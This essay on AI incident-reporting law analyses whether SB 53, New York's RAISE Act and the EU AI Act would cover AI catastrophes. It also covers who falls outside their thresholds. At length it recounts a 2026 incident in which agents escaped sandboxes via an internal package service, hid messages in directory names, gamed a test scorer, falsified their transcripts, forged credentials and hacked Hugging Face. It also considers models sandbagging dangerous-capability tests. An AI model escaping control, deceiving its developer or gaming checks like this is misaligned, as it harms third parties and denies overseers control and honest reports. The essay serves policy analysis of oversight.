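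None of the supporters above claims that disclosure is the best measure in every scenario. Ball and Kokotajlo call transparency "lower-downside" than other potential regulations, which is close to the regret reading. Casper and colleagues come closer to saying that it does no harm. But doing no harm is a low standard, since having no new law also meets it. The claim worth testing is that disclosure helps appreciably in all four scenarios and makes none of them worse.

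### Seven premises

Disclosure could help most directly by giving someone a warning that they use to prevent a catastrophe. The first six of these premises must hold for that to happen, and the seventh must hold for disclosure to be harmless.

1. The developer is covered. The law applies to whoever is building the dangerous system.
2. The event is reportable. What happened falls into a category that the law requires developers to disclose.
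3. The signs are legible. An observer with ordinary access can notice the warning signs and interpret them correctly.
4. The developer looks and reports. It searches for such signs and passes on what it finds.
5. Someone can act. The information reaches a person or institution with the power and skill to respond, and they use it.
6. The report comes in time. There is still time for the response to work.
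7. Disclosure makes no scenario worse. For example, it doesn't intensify a race between developers.

A warning fails if any one of the first six premises fails, so their probabilities multiply:

P(warning prevents the catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the probability that a premise holds, given that all the earlier ones do. Even if each p is 80%, the chance that all six premises hold is only about 26%.

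The next table applies the formula to the four scenarios. All the probabilities are invented, and the later evidence may support quite different ones.

| Scenario | Covered | Reportable | Legible | Reported | Someone acts | In time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.1% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5% |
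| Multipolar failure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9% |
| Corrupted succession | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9.1% |

Most of the individual figures are 50% or higher, yet in every row a warning prevents fewer than one catastrophe in ten. The main obstacle also differs by scenario, so a reform that greatly improves the odds in one may barely affect another. Under takeover, the main problem is time. Doubling that figure to 0.6 would double the product to about 10%, while extending the law to every developer would raise it only to 5.7%. Under gradual disempowerment there is plenty of time, but the law may not treat anything that happens as a reportable event.

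A disclosure law that imposes little burden is well worth passing even if it prevents only one catastrophe in twenty. *Radical Optionality* argues that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive soon, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome will be worth doing. It includes reporting and transparency requirements among the steps governments can take without creating significant barriers to innovation.

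The same reasoning makes small harms matter. The seventh premise is left out of the product because any harm that disclosure causes has to be subtracted from the benefit. In the multipolar row, disclosure prevents about two catastrophes in every hundred. If it also caused three, it would make that scenario worse overall. The law might still do more good than harm across all four scenarios, but it would no longer be threat-model-agnostic.

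### When the premises depend on one another

The premises aren't independent, because a careful company is more likely to look for problems, understand what it finds and report quickly. The formula allows for this, since each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. But anyone who estimates each premise separately and multiplies the averages will introduce an error.

Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 90% chance of satisfying each of three premises, while the other half are careless and have a 30% chance. The average for each premise is 60%, and multiplying the three averages gives 22%. But careful developers satisfy all three 73% of the time and careless ones 3%, so the true figure is 38%. In this example, treating the premises as independent makes disclosure look worse than it is.

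Treating the premises as independent can also make disclosure look better than it is. Early signs may be hard to interpret, while clear signs may appear only when it is nearly too late. Suppose half of all signs have a 20% chance of being clear and an 80% chance of coming in time, and the other half have these figures reversed. Both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance that a sign is both clear and timely, but the true figure is 16%. Anyone who objects that the premises are connected therefore still has to say how they are connected.

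A developer may also produce more than one warning. Ten independent chances to prevent a catastrophe, each with a 5% probability of success, would give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, so near misses could be very valuable. However, repeated warnings often share a weakness. If nobody at the responsible agency can interpret a technical report, the tenth report will probably do no more good than the first.

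### Benefits that need no warning

Disclosure can also do good without anyone spotting a warning sign, and the product above leaves these benefits out.

Disclosure may improve how companies behave internally. Without a duty to document dangers, companies have a reason to avoid writing them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance in which an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design flaw, and the email later hurts the company in a lawsuit. A documentation duty makes it harder to keep such problems off the record. If courts and the public can compare companies' records, each company also has a reason to improve the practices it must describe.

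Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain how disclosure could work through ordinary negligence law. American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry was doing. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Published AI safety practices could similarly help a court decide which precautions were reasonable. Kierans and colleagues caution that documentation rules can produce superficial compliance instead of a real safety culture. Companies probably have less incentive to take precautions when only a few officials read the documents, as with California's summaries of risk from internal use.

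Regular disclosure also gives officials practice and time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, considers what companies could share before they train a frontier model. With this information, outside testers could arrange staff and governments could prepare their cyber defences. Governments that aren't taken by surprise are also less likely to overreact. Officials could check a company's figures against one another, because a model's expected capability should roughly match the planned computing power, data and training time. A mismatch would give them a reason to ask questions even if nothing had gone wrong.

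The state laws provide only part of this benefit, since they require no such advance notice. Belfield also recognises a risk that if companies published their training dates, competitors might change their own plans to try to beat those companies.

The remaining benefit of disclosure is better laws later. Companies may fear that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. This answers the objection well, but the benefit depends on having enough time to legislate. A rapid takeover could be over before legislators had read the first reports. Gradual disempowerment might leave years, but a company's summary of catastrophic risk would probably contain little about lost wages or political influence. For that scenario, a more useful item on Casper and colleagues' list is a requirement that developers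 monitor and periodically report how people use their systems and with what effects.

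## Which events count as critical safety incidents

California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether they were right depends on how the law defines a critical safety incident. That definition also affects how much warning incident reports can give.

### California's four categories

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The full wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws.

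One category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including changing them or copying them out, if it results in death or bodily injury. Even if a foreign intelligence service stole the most capable model's weights, the theft would not fall into this category until it led to death or injury.

Another critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault,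 extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute doesn't specify whether the harm itself must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. The more natural reading is that it must, and the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes the property trigger as more than $1 billion in actual damage. One could still argue that a risk of mass death has "materialized" when an attack that could have killed hundreds kills three.

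Loss of control of a frontier model is also a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough. The statute doesn't define loss of control, and John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told California legislators that the term has both technical and legal meanings. He said the company considers, among other factors, whether a model is working towards the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. By the first test, a model that hacked a hospital to finish its assigned task might still count as under control.

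The remaining category is deception, and it requires no harm. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

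Earlier drafts of the bill covered more incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the drafters limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, which was one of their concessions to opponents.

This narrowing also weakened the 24-hour rule for incidents that put lives at imminent risk, because most events count as critical safety incidents only after they have hurt someone. Unless the model has deceived its developer, reports under the rule can rarely warn anyone before the first injury.

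### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where AI developers share models and data. OpenAI's agents had no instructions to go there and were supposed to stay in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's code can affect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes had one opening. Agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

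The trouble began in training, before the evaluation that led to the attack. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually began using the service as a message board. On 26 May an agent got online by making Artifactory send a request on its behalf. A month later agents exploited a flaw that gave them administrator access to Artifactory, and on 4 July their activity overloaded and crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people handling the outage didn't realise what it meant.

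OpenAI then resumed an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can hack. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its public products. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

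By 8 July, agents that were stuck had built a new message board by hiding messages in directory names. About 1,200 agents used it over the next few days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records.

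The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents would have received the same scores if they had simply submitted their flags and stopped.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Over the next two days agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, gain administrator-level control of several groups of machines and collect more passwords. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

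Some of the agents recognized that this was wrong. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without permission, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of what the agents wanted. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and searching Hugging Face for answers. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's account is based on about 1,300 transcripts and seems better supported, although its staff had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools they call unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

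Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

### Did SB 53 cover the attack?

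At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's emergency office, said the OpenAI event did not meet the threshold in SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He acknowledged that the state had learned of this and similar incidents from voluntary announcements, not from mandatory reports. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

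The office was almost certainly right about the harm-based categories. No deaths or injuries were reported. The attack resembled the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because agents that had evaded their developer carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But nothing made public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" for serious cyberattacks that fall short of that figure.

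Neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan discussed the deception category. The Assembly's background paper also omits it, describing reportable incidents only in terms of death, injury and damage. The omission is significant because deception is the only category that could have applied.

The agents used deceptive techniques. METR found that they researched how to falsify the records of their own activity, and that some made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. On 13 July, agents also forged administrator credentials for Artifactory, which amounts to presenting a false identity to OpenAI's access controls.

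It is less clear whether this subverted OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The agents falsified transcripts to fool a test scorer, and a company could argue that a scorer only awards marks, so it is neither a control nor a monitor. OpenAI's main monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, wasn't running on these evaluations, so the agents couldn't have deceived it. But a developer relies on transcripts to find out what its models did, as OpenAI's investigators had to. The forged credentials are a clearer case, because they gave the agents access that OpenAI's controls were meant to prevent.

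The law also exempts deception in some evaluations, but only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking, and the agents' intended targets did not include OpenAI's own sandbox or record-keeping. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

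OpenAI could reply that a model is already invited to get past controls in a hacking test with the safeguards turned down, so breaking out is a more extreme form of the behavior being tested. But nobody asked for an escape in OpenAI's test, and the argument would be stronger in a case KQED mentions where a researcher did. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model got out of an isolated system and sent a message, as the researcher had challenged it to do. It then built itself a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had perhaps not asked for.

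Reading the exception to cover every evaluation would also defeat much of its purpose, which is to let developers set traps for their models without filing a report each time a trap works. That reading would exempt the setting where developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. The exception doesn't cover the events of May and June, when agents first broke through Artifactory, under any reading, because those happened in training runs, not evaluations.

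The condition about catastrophic risk gives OpenAI a better argument. The company did call the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot", which suggests that its estimate of the danger had gone up. But under the statute, the deception has to demonstrate the increased risk, and the falsified transcripts were a minor part of the story. The most alarming thing the agents did was the hacking. OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. The statute doesn't provide a baseline for "increased" either, so a developer could compare the risk with its last assessment, its previous model or its public products.

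The evaluation exception probably didn't apply, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the catastrophic risk condition was met. Snow also gave the office's view 16 days before METR published its findings about falsified records, when there was much less public evidence of deception.

Anthropic's experience that summer shows how odd it is for the duty to report to depend so heavily on deception. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the model's instructions described it as offline. The models hadn't broken out of the test environment, and by her account they believed they were still in the exercise. The victims were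 in much the same position as Hugging Face, but there is hardly any argument that these cases had to be reported.

### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's definition closely, so it is probably just as uncertain whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The original act was broader. It also covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. SB 1047 had a similar list, which supports Wiener's claim that the bill would have covered the attack because it had several separate triggers. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, but it couldn't have argued that the attack didn't count because no one was injured.

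The FRONTIER bill in Congress returns to this approach, with several triggers that require no harm. That makes it more likely than the current state laws to cover an escape like the one in July. Representative Houchin's remark about that escape suggests that the bill's supporters expect it to.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is based on harm but has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Code of Practice also gives signatories a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention by name. The intrusion at Hugging Face fits this category well.

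OpenAI disclosed the July events to the EU's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. But a company may report out of caution, so the disclosure doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to report. The research model behind most of the attack was for internal use only, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The case for a European duty is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model whose agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset.

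### Three harder cases

Suppose a model deliberately does badly on a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon. It has deceived its developer and undermined the assessment that decides which safeguards it gets. The evaluation exception doesn't apply, because the developer designed the test to measure knowledge of biology. Hiding such a capability could well demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, so this looks like a critical safety incident in California even though nobody has been harmed.

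Now suppose the developer had built the test to catch models hiding their abilities. If the test caught one, the exception would apply and the developer would not have to report it. A developer that looks for this kind of deception may therefore have to tell the state less than one that finds it by accident. The exception is reasonable because contrived tests, like Anthropic's blackmail experiment, may reveal little about ordinary use. But a well-designed test could also provide the best evidence of deception that anyone is likely to get.

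OpenAI believes that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that system had been running and staff had shut the agents down on 10 July, the agents would still have found each other, reached the internet and begun attacking outside services. Officials could have learned nearly as much from this near miss about what such models do when they are stuck, with far less harm to Hugging Face. But because the event would have caused no injury and little damage, California's definition would cover it only if the agents' deception met all the conditions. If a takeover began with escapes that developers caught in time, state officials might not learn of any of them.

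Slow harm fits the definitions worst. Suppose that over a year, unsupervised models steal $20 million from each of 60 companies. The total is $1.2 billion, but California's threshold applies to a single incident, and these may be 60 incidents that each fall far below it. Prosecutors could argue that the thefts were all one incident if the models coordinated, as the agents did in July, but that would be hard to maintain if the models acted separately.

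Gradual disempowerment may not even involve theft. A company that replaces its staff with AI has committed no crime and injured nobody, and SB 53 doesn't count a fall in share values as damage to property. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" helps when harm has many causes, but there must still be an incident or malfunction to report. Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents wouldn't solve this, because the harm is a trend.

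| Event | California and New York | EU Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, no injury | No | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach |
| The Hugging Face attack | California's office said no; arguable as deception | Probably, at least for the released model |
| Model hides a dangerous ability | Possibly, unless the test was looking for this | Probably not, without harm |
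| Escape that the developer stops in time | Only if it involved qualifying deception | Probably not, without harm or a serious breach |
| Gradual loss of jobs and influence | No | Probably not |

### Broad and narrow triggers

A harm-based trigger makes an event reportable once it has caused damage. A precursor-based trigger applies earlier, when an event makes later damage more likely. SB 53 relies mostly on harm-based triggers. The usual defence of this approach, which the spokesperson hinted at in a comment to Mission Local, is that if every irregularity were reportable, officials would spend their time on trivial cases and might miss the serious ones.

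AI agents misbehave often, usually in small ways, which makes it hard to decide which events developers should have to report. OpenAI says most of its models' cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website. Suppose a developer's monitors raise 1,000 alerts in a year. In 20 of them, an agent has acted outside its permitted environment, and one of those 20 ends in an injury. If each report takes half a day to review, reviewing all 1,000 alerts would take 500 working days, more than two analysts could manage in a year. If developers had to report only injuries, officials would receive one report and not learn of the other 19 escapes. If developers had to report every escape, officials could review all 20 reports in ten days.

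The numbers are invented, but a moderately broad trigger also looks manageable from the few real counts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents faked results, escaped from test environments or worked against what users wanted. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even a small office could read 80 short reports. But both counts include only what somebody noticed, and they would rise as companies ran more agents and monitored them better.

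METR advises companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. A law could similarly require a few lines about every escape and a full analysis of the serious ones. OpenAI already sorts alerts in a similar way. For the most severe, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

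Legislators also need to distinguish how broad a reporting trigger is from how clear it is. California's deception category is narrow, but so hard to apply that lawyers could argue over nearly every condition in the Hugging Face case. A duty to report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would be broader in one sense, since it requires neither injury nor deception, but an engineer could apply it in minutes. It would have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three intrusions. Adding escapes from a test environment would also cover near misses. A model that hides its abilities would still need a separate, vaguer rule, because recognising that behaviour takes judgement.

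A clear reporting trigger also needs a rule for counting incidents. The July attack involved about 700 agents and lasted several days, so a developer could report it as one incident or as hundreds. Requiring one report for each connected series of events would keep the number of reports down, but the developer would also have to describe the scale.

California would have to pass another law to make any of these changes. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review that the statute requires from the Department of Technology covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not the definition of critical safety incident. New York's new office could make such changes sooner by writing a rule.

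## Developers and models outside the laws

California's yearly review covers the definitions that decide who has to report. The first premise, that the law applies to whoever is building the dangerous system, depends on those definitions. A better definition of an incident doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the builder.

### Two thresholds

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds: 10^26 training operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. The operations include any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples), so a company can't stay under the computing threshold by training in stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a frontier model. The revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year and includes revenue from the company's affiliates.

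Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers above both lines, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. A developer above only the computing line has fewer duties, and the civil penalty in AGORA's copy of the statute applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would therefore break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version that became law, limits its main fines in the same way.

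| Developer's position under SB 53 | Framework and internal-use summaries | Transparency report at release | Incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above both lines | Yes | Full | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| Above the computing line only | No | Basic details | Yes | None |
| Below the computing line | No | No | No | None |

California's legislators chose this narrow scope. To meet objections, the drafters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need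 another law.

The number of models above the threshold is growing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful exceed it today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover more models without being amended, although many of the newly covered models will be well behind the best by then.

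### Who falls outside

A laboratory can be rich without having revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, reached a valuation of about $32 billion in 2025 before it had a product to sell. Outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model above the law's computing threshold. If a company without revenue trained such a model and used it only for its own research, California would not require a framework or summaries of internal risk. It would not require a transparency report either, because the company hadn't released the model. The company would only have to report incidents, with no fine for failing to do so, even though corrupted succession could begin there.

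The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that took in $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. A parent company's revenue counts, so a big technology firm can't escape the test by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. But an investor that doesn't control the laboratory is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count, however much it invests.

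Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include foreign developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no express geographic limit. A foreign company that develops and uses its best model only at home is therefore outside New York's law. California's law may still apply, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. Foreign companies that want American customers have a reason to comply anyway, but those that give their models away have less reason to.

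Government projects mostly fall outside the laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person", and so a developer, as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental body. The Illinois text uses the same definition, so a government laboratory is not a developer in either state, whether it belongs to the US or the Chinese government. California's AI chapter doesn't define "person", but it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities and Empire AI, a research computing consortium that received $90 million in capital grants from the state budget.

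It is less clear whether the laws cover people who modify a published model. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10^23 so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The result is still a frontier model, because the original training counts towards the total. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the start-up used only a thousandth of that. A prosecutor could argue that the start-up inherits the original total, but then every hobbyist who adjusts a large open model would also be a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

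SB 1047 also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. That rule would not have covered the start-up either, because it used one three-hundredth of that amount. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing than building the model, so a computing threshold low enough to cover the people who do it would cover almost everyone.

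### Capable models below the computing line

Training keeps getting more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, which means that engineers can reach the same capability with half as much computing power. If that rate continues, a capability that first took C operations falls to the threshold after this many months:

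16 × log₂(C / 10^26)

The compute needed for a capability that first took 2 × 10^26 operations falls to the reporting threshold after 16 months. For one that took 10^27, this takes about 53 months. From then on, any developer that has caught up with the best methods can build an equally capable model without any duty to report. These periods assume that training efficiency improves at a rough historical average rate, and a faster rate would shorten them in proportion.

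Distillation is quicker. Developers use it to train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. In an invented example, a teacher with 1 trillion parameters trains on 80 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^26 operations and puts its developer well over the line. A student with 100 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion that the teacher wrote:

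6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the threshold. Producing the teacher's text might add 2 × 10^24 operations, which would still leave the total far below the threshold if the law counted them. The student will probably be worse than its teacher overall, but it may come close on the subjects the teacher's answers covered. If those included computer security, the student could be dangerously good at hacking without any state law treating it as a frontier model.

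New York's legislature anticipated this problem and covered distilled models in the original RAISE Act, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version leaves them out. The change matters less than it may seem, because the original clause mainly reached the small models of companies that the act already covered. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the clause applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The student above would have qualified, since it would cost about $17 million at $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. But the original act placed duties only on large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so a newcomer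 that spent $17 million on a single student would have had no duties.

Those small models now fall outside the reporting duties as well. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it. Its whistleblower section refers to foundation models in general, so an employee responsible for handling such risks at a frontier developer could warn the Attorney General about a dangerous distilled model that the company had no duty to report.

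### Why open-weight release breaks incident reporting

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under the state laws, so a frontier developer that does so must still publish a transparency report.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the logs, suspend a user or withdraw the model. OpenAI could reconstruct the July attack because it held the agents' transcripts. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, any records stay with them. The developer can delete the files from its website, but not the copies that others have downloaded. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer of an open-weight model may never discover one, so the model could do a great deal of harm without the developer having anything to report.

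California's definition of a critical safety incident also fits open-weight models badly. One category depends on unauthorised access to the weights, but people rarely need authorisation to get weights that are free to download. The deception category requires a model to deceive its developer, so it excludes a copy that deceives the hospital running it. "Loss of control" poorly describes a model whose developer gave up control on purpose. The category for catastrophic harm works better because it includes a model that evades its user's control, but officials would receive a report only after the harm had happened.

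Independent researchers can test an open-weight model without the company's permission and publish what they find, so the public may learn more about its abilities than about a closed model's. Researchers can also look for signs of misalignment that the developer missed. But they can't see how thousands of strangers are using their copies of the model, which incident reports are supposed to reveal.

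### How long a leader's warning lasts

Narrow coverage would matter less if open models and smaller developers always stayed well behind the leaders. Officials could then use the leaders' disclosures to predict what everyone else would soon be able to build.

The length of the warning is the lag minus the delay in disclosure. The lag is the time between a leader's release of a model and the release of an open-weight model with comparable abilities. The delay is the time between the leader's release and when someone who can act on the danger learns of it. The table uses three possible lags. In the middle column, the leader discovers an incident two months after release and tells California 15 days later. In the last column, the leader releases its model in January 2027 and the public learns of the incident only from the state's summary in January 2028.

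| Lag | Risk in the transparency report | Incident report to officials | Yearly summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months' warning | 2 weeks' warning | 9 months too late |
| 6 months | 6 months' warning | 3½ months' warning | 6 months too late |
| 12 months | 12 months' warning | 9½ months' warning | No warning |

If the lag is three months, only what the leader knew and published at release gives others much time to prepare. They can't wait until the open model is out to prepare, because nobody can recall it then. If the lag is a year, incident reports become quite valuable to officials, but the yearly summary still gives the public no warning.

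The lag is hard to measure. Developers can train their models towards well-known tests, so an open model may match a leader's score without matching its abilities. Comparisons of released models also miss the models that leaders use only internally. If a leader uses a model internally for three and a half months before release, the true gap is that much longer than the public one. Only officials who receive the internal-use summaries may get some of that extra time. Distillation shortens the lag, because rivals can train their own models on the outputs of a leader's released model.

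The forecast is also more reliable for dangerous abilities than for misalignment. If a leader reports that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, officials can reasonably expect other models to do the same after the lag. But OpenAI's agents became obsessed with a test scorer after a particular course of training, and a model that another company trained differently might fail in some other way. A leader's report that it found no misalignment is even weaker evidence about other models, because a follower may have copied the leader's abilities without its precautions.

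### Truthful reports and shared harm

Suppose every developer is covered, looks carefully and reports honestly. Multipolar failure could still go unreported.

In a hypothetical case, four companies have agents that buy electricity for utilities. Each agent is designed to buy early when prices rise, and each company has tested its own agent and found that this saves money. When prices jump during a heatwave, all four agents buy at once, which raises the price further, and they buy again. Some utilities can't afford enough power, and people die in the blackouts that follow. None of the agents deceived its developer, escaped control or committed a crime, so all four companies could truthfully conclude that they had no critical safety incident to report.

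The laws divide responsibility by developer. A company's framework covers its own frontier models, and the company must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The definition of catastrophic risk allows for shared causes, because a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. But the harm must come from one of the listed kinds of incident, which don't include ordinary buying and selling.

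The problem grows quickly with the number of models, because n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If Crowell & Moring's projections are right, the 30 models above the line in 2027 will form 435 pairs, and 200 models in 2030 will form 19,900. Most pairs will never interact or won't matter if they do, and counting pairs leaves out larger groups, such as the four agents needed in the electricity example. Still, no developer has a duty to study any of these pairs, and a company might be unable to, because it has no access to the internals of a competitor's model.

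A state office that receives everyone's reports is better placed to notice a pattern. New York's office can include in its yearly report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could also use its rule-making power to ask large developers how much business their agents do with other companies' agents, which would help detect something like Critch's Production Web. Without such a rule, the office would receive reports about single models and have to guess how agents from different companies interact.

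### Widening coverage

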